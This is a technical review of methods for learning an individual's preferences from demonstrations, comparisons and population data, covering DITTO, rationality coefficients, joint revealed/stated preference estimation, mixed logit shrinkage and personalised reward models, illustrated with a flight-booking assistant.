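With seven examples, each round of drafts yields 70 comparisons between the person's texts and the model's, and nobody has to answer them. The training in step 5 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the logit formula to each pair with

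reward(text) = α × ln(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model from step 2)

where α is a constant. Training widens the gap in reward between the better text and the worse one, so the model becomes more likely to write like the person and less likely to write like its own drafts. Fresh drafts matter. When the researchers used only the first set of drafts, DITTO's win rate against other methods fell from 70% to 57%.

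Step 3 assumes that the person writes better than the model. Shaikh and colleagues' method requires this only on average, but someone who writes worse than the model would teach it her weaknesses.

The DITTO user study had 16 participants, many of them PhD students used to writing prompts for language models. Each participant chose four email tasks and wrote two examples for each of two of them. For the other two, participants compared emails from five methods without knowing which method produced each one.

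| Method | Model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 68.8% |
| Ordinary training on the four examples | Mistral 7B | 55.5% |
| The four examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| A prompt the participant wrote and revised | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| The task alone | GPT-4 | 27.3% |

DITTO was significantly better than every other method, although it used a much smaller model than GPT-4. Each figure is an average over the four other methods, so the table doesn't show how often DITTO beat the participants' own prompts. Still, the results suggest that these people found it easier to show how they write than to describe it. Ellis and Huang's participants similarly conveyed more through choices than through instructions.

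A few examples provided most of the benefit. In a separate test on texts by ten students, with GPT-4 as the judge, increasing the number of examples from one to three raised DITTO's win rate by 12% in relative terms, and increasing it from one to seven raised the win rate by 15%.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also tested demonstrations against comparisons directly. One researcher wrote four emails as demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of emails written by Mistral 7B. Training on the 500 comparisons brought the model no closer to DITTO's results. Comparisons helped when the pairs came from a version of the model already trained on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 of them.

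If an email takes five minutes to write and a pair takes twenty seconds to judge, four emails take 20 minutes and about 500 pairs take almost three hours. Comparing them by what they cost to collect is fairer than counting them. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which studies how to train models for particular tasks on a fixed budget, compares written answers and preference judgments this way.

This result is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from one annotator, an author of the study, and a small model from 2023. The pairs were also unlike what the annotator wanted. One demonstration invites lab mates to "get some EYE SCREAM this weekend". The model's standard drafts would hardly ever contain a joke like that, so choosing the better of two polite emails can't teach the model to make such jokes. Far fewer comparisons might be enough with a newer model that wrote more varied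 drafts, or with a program that chose the pairs carefully.

Later studies have tested DITTO against other ways of using a person's texts. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used writing by 20 authors from the same two collections as Shaikh and colleagues. They put each author's texts in a prompt for newer models, without training them, and had GPT-4o judge which output was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often each approach beat DITTO.

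| Approach | Student emails and essays | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, texts in the prompt | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, texts plus explained mistakes | 53% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, texts in the prompt | 74% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, texts plus explained mistakes | 79.5% | 91.5% |

In the rows with explained mistakes, the model first writes its own drafts and describes how they differ from the author's text, and both the drafts and the descriptions go into the prompt. DITTO still ran on Mistral 7B, so part of the gap comes from the stronger models used in the other rows. *HyPerAlign* (2025) also got good results without training the model on each author, by writing a description of each author's style and putting it in the prompt. In one test with five authors and nine language models, another model acting as judge preferred this method to DITTO more than half the time in 40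 of the 45 combinations.

These results support learning from a person's own texts, but they also suggest that a strong model can do this without DITTO's special training. But a handful of texts isn't always enough. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models saw five samples of an author's writing, and an automatic authorship check accepted about 95% of the emails the models wrote but only 19% of the blog posts.

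None of these three studies repeated the test against 500 comparisons. Other work shows that hundreds aren't always necessary. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, which the system used to adjust answers from GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the adjusted answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Fifteen comparisons were enough because the researchers had already worked out the features on which people's tastes might differ, so the system only had to learn how much each feature mattered to each person. Pădurean and colleagues used their ten dinner comparisons for a similarly limited purpose, to find the best of 20 existing answers.

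### How mistakes change the order

The advantage of demonstrations also depends on how well the person performs the task. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people moving through a grid of coloured tiles. The researchers calculated how much the most informative demonstration and the most informative comparison would reveal at different values of β, the rationality coefficient. Even when β was the same for both types of feedback, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons when people were reliable, and less when they made many mistakes.

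The same reversal occurs with the four flights. Suppose an hour is equally likely to be worth $20, $50 or $400 to the traveller, so her best flight is B, A or C respectively. The table shows how much the assistant can expect to learn from one answer.

| Her reliability | Booking from all four flights | Best single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.17 bits | 0.27 bits |
| β = 1 | 0.60 bits | 0.73 bits |
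| β = 5 | 1.28 bits | 0.92 bits |
| No errors | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |

If the traveller never makes mistakes, the assistant can tell from a booking which of the three values is right, whereas a comparison can only separate one of them from the other two. At β = 1, a booking is harder to interpret, because a traveller who values an hour at $400 should take C but books A 27% of the time, and travellers with the other two values often book A too. If the assistant offers only C and D, she almost always picks C, while the others usually pick D. The comparison helps because it leaves out options that would give the assistant little information if chosen.

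Ghosal and colleagues explain their result in the same way, using a made-up example with a few revealing options and many cautious ones. A person who chooses almost at random usually picks a cautious option from the whole list, but a comparison can limit her choice to two revealing ones.

Their example also shows what comparisons can miss. The traveller might care about many things, so the assistant has to guess which one to ask about, and she may not care about the difference between the two options it offers. A demonstration can show a preference the assistant would never have thought to ask about. For example, she might book an aisle seat on every trip.

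Some mistakes affect only demonstrations. A traveller who wrongly believes that she never misses a tight connection will book too many of them. But if the assistant shows her two completed trips and asks which turned out better, she can answer without knowing the odds. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for whichever kind of feedback a person's bias doesn't affect.

### Why a high β is the riskier guess

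An assistant that doesn't know how reliable the traveller is has to assume some value of β. Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a value usually does more harm than assuming too low a value, because it makes the assistant take her mistakes seriously. They prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the model gives to that choice under her true reward function falls at least as fast as

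exp(−β × shortfall)

where the shortfall is how much less she values her choice than the best option.

Suppose an hour is worth $50 to the traveller, her true β is 1, and she mistakenly picks B over A. The assistant begins with equal odds that an hour is worth $50 or $20. If it assumes the correct β, it lowers the probability of $50 from 0.50 to 0.36. If it assumes β = 5, the probability falls to 0.07, and the assistant is almost certain of the wrong answer. If it assumes β = 0.2, the probability falls only to 0.47. If the assistant assumes too low a β, it needs more answers, but it is less likely to act on a single mistake.

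A low β can still distort the estimates. If the assistant asks about A and B many times and holds her weight on price fixed, it will conclude that an hour is worth $40 with β = 5 and $100 with β = 0.2. The second estimate is further from $50, but flight A is still the best of the four at $100 an hour, whereas at $40 it only ties with D. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β also made the learned rewards less accurate, but the plans based on them were about as good as with the correct β.

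A low β is therefore a sensible default for choosing among familiar options, but it is less safe when the assistant needs the figure itself, for example in a rule about how much it may spend to save an hour.

### Measuring β for each kind of answer

A better solution is to measure how reliable the person is. Ghosal and colleagues do this with a calibration task, in which they tell the person which reward function to pursue, such as how many points each colour is worth, and record her choices. The best estimate of β is the value that makes those choices most probable under the logit formula. In their simulations, five answers for each of four reward functions were enough for the fitted β to work about as well as the true one.

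The assistant could ask the traveller to choose flights for an imaginary colleague who values an hour at $30. If she picks the better flight nine times out of ten when it is better by $100 (one unit), then β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The assistant should estimate β separately for bookings, because finding the best flight on a crowded website is harder than choosing between two flights on a screen.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. For each reward function, they fitted β to the person's answers for the other four.

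Fitting β instead of assuming β = 1 significantly improved what the program learned from demonstrations, but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β then affected both the choice and how the program interpreted the response. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are weaker evidence than 35 trials from different people would be. The study also can't show whether comparisons are generally better than demonstrations, because the researchers had made the demonstrations difficult.

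Calibration also misses any uncertainty the traveller has about her own preferences, because it measures how well she can carry out someone else's. She might choose perfectly for a colleague who values an hour at $30 and still change her mind from day to day about how much she dislikes waiting. The assistant can estimate this variation by asking her repeated questions about her own flights. Ghosal and colleagues also note that an analyst can estimate β without a calibration task, by allowing for every reward function the person might have.

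A single β also can't represent every kind of mistake. In simulations, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Reliability can also change during a session, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that a system might switch to a different kind of feedback when a person gets tired.

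### Six kinds of feedback with plenty of data

Most researchers who learn rewards from feedback use comparisons, partly because they assume that people find them easier than ratings. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested whether other kinds of feedback work as well. They simulated six kinds in ten environments, which included walking robots, a robot arm and driving:

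- ratings of a stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches
- demonstrations
- corrections to a stretch of behaviour
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations
- comparisons of two such groups

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many environments. Scoring or comparing groups of situations generally led to the best behaviour, but there were exceptions. For example, demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot.

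When the researchers added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than rewards learned from descriptions did. Errors had less effect on rewards learned from demonstrations, but these had matched the true reward less closely even without added errors. However, the researchers had to add errors differently for each kind of feedback, for example by disturbing the robot's movements in demonstrations and the scores in ratings, so the same nominal level of error may not represent the same amount of human carelessness.

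The results don't show which kind of feedback an assistant should request on a small budget, because each reward function was learned from about 10,000 pieces of feedback. The success of descriptions is also hard to apply to people, because each description in the simulation was the average true reward of a group of situations. The traveller might say that flights with long layovers score 2 out of 10, but she could hardly calculate an accurate average for thousands of groups.

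In the study, a robot that learned from demonstrations sometimes behaved almost as well as the expert, even though its learned reward function matched the true one poorly. This mismatch is mainly a risk for an assistant that has to weigh options the person has never faced.

### Choosing for one person

A program can make some of these decisions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses which kind of feedback to request based on how informative it is likely to be, what it costs and how likely the person is to give it. It also sometimes tries kinds it has rarely used.

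The difference in time can easily outweigh the difference in information. Suppose a practice booking takes the traveller five minutes and a comparison takes twenty seconds. At β = 5, the booking in the earlier table yields about 0.26 bits a minute, and the comparison yields about 2.8. Later comparisons will yield less as the questions get harder, but so will later bookings from the same list. Practice bookings are therefore a poor use of her ten minutes. This doesn't apply to her past bookings, which take no extra time.

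This is one reason to start with existing demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. Jeon and colleagues also found this order most informative in a simulation. Ghosal and colleagues' results show that it isn't always right, since the assistant may learn less from a few careless bookings than from the same number of simple questions.

The factors can also favour different methods. The traveller knows how to book flights, which favours demonstrations, but she may be less tolerant of a tight connection when the assistant chooses it for her, just as passengers in the driving study often preferred a different style from their own. The assistant can then use her bookings to decide which features to ask about, but it should give more weight to her answers about trips it might book for her. A change of role is less of a concern when the assistant writes her emails, and it will probably learn more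 from a few emails she has already sent than from many comparisons of bland drafts.

| Factor | Demonstrations are better when | Comparisons are better when |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | She does the task well and knows the odds | She makes many mistakes but can judge a finished result |
| Cost per answer | She already has past choices, texts or edits | A new demonstration would take minutes and a comparison seconds |
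| Coverage of the options | The system can't yet produce what she wants, or doesn't know what to ask about | The system can show her good options that differ in a few known ways |
| Intended use | The system will do the same task in her style | She will be in a different role, or the system must rank options she wouldn't choose herself |

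## Combining sources and borrowing from other people's data

Once the traveller has made some bookings and answered some questions, the assistant can fit one reward function to all of this evidence, on the assumption that her bookings and answers express the same values. It can also draw on other travellers' data, which helps most when it has little data from her, but this assumes that she resembles them.

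### One set of weights and two levels of noise

To combine two sources, the analyst adds up the log probability of every observation under a single set of weights:

log L = Σ log P(booking; β₁, w) + Σ log P(answer; β₂, w)

The first sum runs over her bookings and the second over her comparisons. Her weights w on price and layover are the same in both, but each source has its own rationality coefficient β, because she may take more care with her own money than in a survey. Choices depend only on β multiplied by w, so the analyst sets one β to 1 and estimates the other relative to it.

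Around 1990, the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a method for pooling revealed and stated preference data. Faster trips usually cost more, so it is hard to separate the effects of price and time using records of real trips, but a survey can vary the two independently.

Suppose the analyst first fits each source separately. Each coefficient in the table is β multiplied by a weight.

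| Source | Coefficient per $100 | Coefficient per hour | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | −1.0 | −0.5 | $50 |
| Bookings, if the values agree | −2.0 | −1.0 | $50 |
| Bookings, if the values conflict | −2.0 | −0.2 | $10 |

If the bookings give −2.0 and −1.0, both coefficients are twice those from the comparisons. Her values are the same and she is more reliable when she books, so the joint fit can use all the data to estimate one figure of $50. If the bookings give −2.0 and −0.2, the price coefficient is twice as large but the layover coefficient is only 0.4 times as large, so no single change in β can produce both.

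Using one β for both sources can distort the estimate even when the values agree. Suppose her bookings differed almost only in price and the comparisons almost only in layover. The price coefficient of −2.0 would then come from the bookings and the coefficient of −0.5 for an hour of layover from the comparisons, giving an estimate of $25 an hour. The analyst can estimate the difference in noise only if at least one feature varies in both sources.

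A direct statement can enter as a third term. If the analyst treats her stated $50 as a measurement with a standard error of $20, it counts as much as about six well-placed comparisons at β = 1. This assumes that the errors in her statement and her answers are independent. If she exaggerates her dislike of waiting in both, combining them makes the assistant more confident but not more accurate.

### Testing whether the sources agree

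Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a standard test in 1993. The analyst fits the two sources separately, then together with shared weights and separate βs, and calculates

test statistic = 2 × [(log L of bookings + log L of comparisons) − log L of the joint fit]

The separate fits always do at least as well because they have more free parameters. If the statistic is too large to attribute to chance, the analyst rejects the shared weights. With two weights, the usual cutoff is 3.84.

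In the conflicting case, ten bookings from the four flights and twenty well-placed comparisons would give standard errors of about $13 and $11, treating the price coefficients as known. The $40 gap would produce a statistic of about 5.6, which is large enough to reject. With half as much data, the same gap would produce a statistic of about 2.8, which is too small to reject. An assistant with one user will therefore often fail to detect a real conflict.

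*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) applied joint estimation to people's choices between train, bus and car for travel between two districts in Japan. The rail operator wanted to know how many people would switch to rail if it ran more trains with high-grade carriages. The researchers could not predict this from past trips alone, so they also asked people which mode they would choose if the service changed. The joint model predicted that rail's share would rise from 73.5% to 77.4%.

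An hour of business travel was worth about $10 according to real trips, $3 according to the survey and $4 according to the joint fit. The log-likelihoods that Morikawa and colleagues published give a test statistic of 14.3, against a cutoff of 7.8 for their four shared weights, so the test clearly rejects sharing them. But the survey model used only bus and car passengers, while the trip data also included rail passengers, so some of the conflict may come from differences between the two groups. The joint estimate was close to the survey's figure partly because the survey supplied 434 of the 689 observations.

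Many of those observations were repeated answers from the same respondents. *Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular pooling method for treating such answers as independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The traveller's twenty answers have the same problem if she gives them all in one sitting, because her mood that day can affect them all.

*Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) simulated buyers whose true preferences were known and found that the test can also miss a problem when both sources are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. For example, her bookings may understate her dislike of waiting because her long layovers were in the city where her sister lives, and her survey answers may understate it because imaginary waiting is painless. If both give $20, the test finds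 perfect agreement. The test can also wrongly reject shared weights when the real choices come from only a few distinct menus, as they might for someone who books the same route every month.

### When the sources disagree

If the analyst ignores the conflict between $50 and $10, the joint fit will give about $32, since the two sources are about equally precise. That figure may describe none of her choices. Suppose she would pay $10 to avoid an hour of waiting in her sister's city, where she can go out for lunch, and $50 anywhere else. In other cities, an assistant that uses $32 will book flight B instead of A, which leaves her $50 worse off. In her sister's city, it will spend up to $32 to avoid an hour of waiting, though she would pay only $10.

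The remedy is to add a feature for layovers near her sister and refit the model, so that one reward function can explain both sources. Helveston and colleagues describe a similar partial solution, keeping separate weights for the features that conflict and sharing the remaining weights across sources. Morikawa and colleagues kept separate estimates of people's baseline preferences for rail and bus, which differed significantly between the survey and real trips.

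Averaging is also wrong when one source contains a mistake, for example if the $10 comes from bookings where the traveller saw only the first few results. The assistant should correct the choice set or leave those bookings out, because even a small weight on them would bias the estimate.

If the assistant can't explain the conflict, it should keep both figures. It can use the one from the situation most like the coming decision, and show her both flights when the figures lead to different bookings. An assistant built on a language model can also put all the evidence in a prompt and have the model combine it, but the model may favour the less accurate source, as Claude did in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

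### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used the same idea to train robots. Their method, DemPref, works as follows:

1. The person demonstrates the task by steering the robot.
2. The robot gives more probability to weights under which the demonstration earns a high reward. This becomes its starting belief, or prior.
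3. The robot generates two new paths, chosen so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.
4. The person picks one, the robot updates its belief, and the process returns to step 3.

Demonstrations and comparisons have separate βs. In the earlier example, $50 and $20 an hour start out equally likely. If β is 1 for both sources, the traveller's booking of A raises the probability of $50 to 0.65, and picking A over B in the first question then raises it to 0.77. If her bookings are less reliable, with β = 0.5, the probability is 0.57 after the booking and 0.71 after the comparison.

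Given the same data, Bayes' rule leads to the same belief whichever source comes first. But the order affects which data the robot collects, because it uses its current belief to choose the next question. If it starts with a demonstration, it doesn't have to use questions to rule out weights that are clearly wrong.

DemPref's published formula for step 2 simplifies the logit formula by leaving out its denominator, which depends on the weights. The robot therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if they would give the alternatives a higher one.

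In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. The demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true reward function, so they were better than many people's would be. Even so, in the robot arm task, three demonstrations worked less well than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong reward weights.

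In an extended version, the demonstration stays on the screen as a third option. The person ranks all three paths, and the winner goes into the next question. The probability of a ranking is calculated by applying the logit formula first to the winner and then to the runner-up, and multiplying the results. For example, at β = 1 the traveller would rank A, D and B in that order with probability 0.41 × 0.57 = 0.24. In the simulations, the robot learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five. Keeping the demonstration on the screen helped most when it was a poor one, because the person could quickly replace it with something better.

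Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. Each person trained it once with ordinary IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They said that the DemPref robot did the task better and that they would rather use DemPref again. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in ease of use was not. Many had trouble steering the arm, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each new question.

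The robots trained with IRL often didn't reach for the target at all. They had learned to put so much weight on avoiding collisions that they stayed away when the obstacle was closer than in training. The study shows that comparisons can compensate for poor demonstrations, but not how much the demonstration helped, because nobody trained a robot with comparisons alone.

DemPref is now mainly of historical interest. A longer paper the following year, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, replaced its rule for choosing questions with the expected-information rule, which avoids questions such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The paper also proved that a robot learns most by collecting demonstrations before it asks questions, since it can adapt its questions to the demonstrations but not the other way round. The proof covers only the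 order of collection, not whether every demonstration is worth the effort. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, extended the approach to rankings, answers on a scale and preferences that change during a task.

### Estimating one person's weights from a population

Even with both sources, the assistant may have only a few observations of the traveller. Economists have long used other people's choices to fill the gap. In a mixed logit model, each person follows the logit formula with their own weights, and the weights vary across the population according to a distribution g, often a bell curve. The probability of one person's choices is

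P(choices) = ∫ P(choices | w) × g(w) dw

which averages the logit probability over all the weights the person might have. The analyst first estimates the centre and spread of g from everyone's choices. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution for one person:

h(w) ∝ P(her choices | w) × g(w)

A computer usually approximates both by simulation. It draws many sets of weights from g and calculates how probable her choices would be under each set. Her estimate is the average of these sets, each counted in proportion to that probability.

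The population distribution acts as a prior, much as a demonstration does in DemPref. Suppose travellers value an hour at $30 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. The table shows the estimate for a traveller whose own answers point to $50 and for one whose answers point to $120. As before, the answers are well placed and β = 1.

| Number of her own answers | Weight on her own answers | Estimate if they point to $50 | Estimate if they point to $120 |
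|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $30 | $30 |
| 5 | 31% | $36 | $58 |
| 20 | 64% | $43 | $88 |
| 100 | 90% | $48 | $111 |

Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. After five answers, the assistant would book D for the first traveller, although D is worth $20 less to her than A. After twenty, it would book A. Shrinkage is still sensible after five answers, because most people whose first few answers suggest $50 happened to answer a little unusually and are closer to the average.

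Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested such estimates on 361 American households. Each household made 8 to 12 hypothetical choices among four electricity suppliers, which differed in price, contract length and other features. The researchers held back each household's last choice and predicted it from the others. Using only the population distribution, their model gave the chosen option an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Adding each household's earlier choices raised this to 0.50.

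An individual's estimated preference could even be the opposite of the average. Most customers disliked long contracts, but one customer's choices suggested that he would pay extra for one. An assistant relying only on the average would have offered him the wrong contract.

Predictions got worse for 101 of the 361 households, by an average of 0.11, and improved for the other 260, by an average of 0.25. Revelt and Train suggest that the last question may have involved trade-offs that the earlier ones didn't cover, or that some people answered erratically.

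They also simulated customers whose true weights they knew, with a standard deviation of 1 across the population. The average error was 0.8 without any individual choices, about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. Most of the reduction came from the first ten choices. However, each choice was among three options, and the simulation used the correct population distribution, which a real analyst has to estimate.

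People can also differ in how consistently they choose. A traveller with coefficients of −1.0 and −0.5 and another with −2.0 and −1.0 both value an hour at $50, but the second chooses more consistently. A model of differing tastes may treat them as having different values. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports an argument that much of the apparent variation in people's weights comes from differences in noise rather than taste, and develops a model that allows both to differ. If noise explains most of the variation, other people's data are a better guide to her value of time than a mixed logit would suggest.

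For someone with no recorded choices, a mixed logit gives only the population's distribution of weights. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, instead use machine learning to predict a person's weights from characteristics such as age and income. Their best model performed marginally better than the alternatives on a large set of real trips. But two people with the same characteristics get the same weights even if they choose differently. An assistant should therefore use the prediction only as a starting point and update it with the traveller's own choices.

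### Personalised reward models for language models

A mixed logit needs a list of features, and nobody has a complete list of what makes an AI's answer good. Many personalised reward models for language models therefore learn the features as well. They give user i's reward for an answer as

reward = λ(i, 1) × feature 1 + λ(i, 2) × feature 2 + …

In low-rank reward models, a neural network learns a small number of features from everyone's comparisons, and each user has their own set of weights λ on those features. Because there are few features, a few comparisons can determine a new user's weights. Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) uses a neural network to turn a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describe the user. A shared reward model then takes those numbers as an input. Researchers can test such methods on PRISM, a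 dataset of individual people's feedback on language models (Kirk et al., 2024).

In the reward factorization study, volunteers usually preferred answers adjusted to their own comparisons, which is one of the more encouraging results with real users. But Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies report that personalised models beat shared ones, while Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that shared models often matched or beat personalised ones, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of their answers. Developers therefore can't assume that personalising an assistant will help.

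Kang tries to explain when borrowing from other people's data helps. He analyses a fixed group of users who repeatedly choose among answers while a system learns the shared features and everyone's weights together. He measures regret, the reward that users lose because the system's top recommendation isn't their true favourite. If the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, according to the theorem, it keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

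"Diverse enough" means that any error in the features that would change a recommendation would show up in at least one user's choices. Suppose the system has only two users, whose weights on price and duration are −1.0 and −0.5 for one and −2.0 and −1.0 for the other. Both are indifferent to paying $50 more for a flight that is one hour shorter, so if the system described a flight as $50 more expensive and one hour shorter than it really was, neither user's choices would reveal the error. The choices of a third user with weights of −2.0 and −0.2 could reveal it, because an hour is worth only $10 to her. Kang proves that users are diverse enough if their weights point in enough different directions to cover every feature.

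The claim that diversity is necessary is less convincing when applied to existing users. If two candidate reward models recommend different answers to someone, each by a clear margin, they also predict different choices by that person, so enough of that person's own data should distinguish the models, however similar the other users are. The paper's theorem on learning from a fixed dataset doesn't list diversity among its assumptions. Diversity probably matters more for newcomers, whom Kang's theorems don't cover. A system that has seen only people who value an hour at $50 may have learned price and layover as a single feature, and would need far more than a few answers to serve someone who values an hour at $10.

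His simulations fit the theory, with most mistakes occurring early. But the main one had just ten users, ran for 400,000 rounds and tested only a diverse group, so it doesn't show what happens without diversity or how well the system would do after twenty answers from each person.

A language model can also supply the information about the population. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude predicted strangers' choices better than chance, presumably because its training had taught it what people tend to choose. The interview system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) relies on such general knowledge. This avoids training a separate model on each user's sparse data, but the analyst can't see how strongly the language model pulls its estimate of the user towards what it has learned is typical.

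### What unusual people lose

Shrinkage lowers the average error across a population by accepting larger errors for unusual people. With five answers from each traveller, the typical error is about $22 an hour without population data and about $12 with it. But a traveller who values an hour at $120 will on average get an estimate of $58, and the assistant will keep offering them long layovers until they have answered many more questions.

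Part of the problem is that a bell curve makes a value of $120 almost impossible. The analyst can allow for outliers by assuming, for example, that one traveller in twenty comes from a wider distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of $80. Five answers that suggest a value of $120 then give an estimate of $98 instead of $58. Estimates for people near the average barely change, and five answers that suggest $50 still give $36.

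Fitting a single reward function to everyone can disadvantage people with strong preferences. Suppose 70% of travellers like a cheap overnight connection slightly, by 1 unit, and 30% dislike it by 10 units. At β = 1, about 51% of answers will favour the connection, so the fitted model will recommend it even though its average value is −2.3. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that the usual method gives less weight to people whose choices are nearly certain, and so to those who care most. Their alternative reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% in a simulation based on real users. It is guaranteed to work only when tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, which they aren't in the overnight example. An assistant that starts every new user with a shared model should therefore ask early about things that a minority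 strongly dislikes.

Collecting more answers eventually corrects a wrong weight but can't add a missing feature. Revelt and Train left out features that had no significant effect across all households, and acknowledged that some customers might still have cared about them. If a shared model has no feature for how an airline treats its staff, the assistant will misinterpret the traveller's boycott however often she repeats it, unless she explains her reason and the assistant can add a feature that applies only to her.

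## Checking that the learned values are the person's own

Suppose all this evidence puts the value of an hour at $50. That figure may reflect what the traveller values, or it may come mostly from other travellers' data, a feature missing from the model, or a list of flights that the assistant sorted. A good fit doesn't rule out any of these, so the assistant has to test the estimate on evidence that didn't produce it.

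### Predicting choices the assistant held back

The simplest test is to fit the reward function to some of her choices and predict the rest. An accuracy of 80% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistently she answers.

Suppose she gives her usual answer to a question with probability p, independently each time. Two answers to the same question agree if both are the usual one or neither is, so

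agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

No model can do better than to predict her usual answer every time, which is right with probability p. Solving for p gives

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

If her repeat answers agree 82% of the time, the square root of 2 × 0.82 − 1 is 0.8, and the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting her answers is (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%. A model can therefore predict her answers more accurately than she repeats them, because her second answer contains new random error and the model's prediction doesn't.

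The formula assumes that every question is equally noisy. Suppose instead that she always answers 64% of the questions the same way and tosses a coin for the other 36%. Her answers still agree 82% of the time, but no model's expected accuracy can exceed 82%. Every other mixture of noise levels that gives 82% agreement puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%. Memory can also distort the estimate, since someone who recalls her first answer will look more consistent than she is.

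With one user, both numbers are rough. With twenty repeated questions, an agreement rate of 82% has a standard error of about 9 points, and one standard error either way puts the equal-noise ceiling between 84% and 95%. Twenty held-out choices give a similarly imprecise estimate of the model's accuracy. These estimates are good enough to identify a bad model but too rough to choose between two decent ones.

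Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, measured consistency on a much larger scale. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, then repeated 88 of them two to four weeks later. People matched their own earlier answers with a score of 81.7%. A language model that had read each person's other answers scored 71.7%, or 88% of the human figure. But random guessing scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of the human figure. Measured from guessing upwards, the model covered only 56% of the distance. (The score gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, so the 90% ceiling doesn't apply to it.)

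A baseline that knows only the person's demographics is harder to beat than guessing. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from an earlier project that built models of individual people from interviews and surveys. On a general social survey, these models matched people's answers 0.86 times as well as people matched their own when asked again, but a model given only demographics reached 0.74. Much of the score therefore reflected what demographically similar people tend to say.

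Averages can also hide large errors on particular subjects. In one of Toubia and colleagues' scenarios, about 45% of people refused a risky vaccine, but only 4% of their simulated counterparts did. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that accuracy on held-out answers doesn't establish how many future questions a researcher can skip. Similarly, an assistant that predicts ordinary bookings well may still need to ask the person about spending a night in an airport.

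### Scores of personalised reward models

Researchers usually test personalised reward models on held-out comparisons too. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several published methods with a single reward model shared by all users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, each with one answer that meets a particular user's requirements and one designed to avoid them.

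| Test | Best personalised model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, with simple differences in style (Rezk and colleagues) | 87.0% | 73.7%, shared reward model |
| Varied conversations from PRISM (Rezk and colleagues) | 62.7% | 64.5%, shared reward model |
| Questions about society and culture (Ma and colleagues) | 67.6% | 75.5%, general-purpose language model |

Personalisation helped when users' tastes differed in a simple way and each new user had supplied about 100 comparisons. It didn't help on PRISM, where new users had supplied about 15 each and the conversations covered many subjects.

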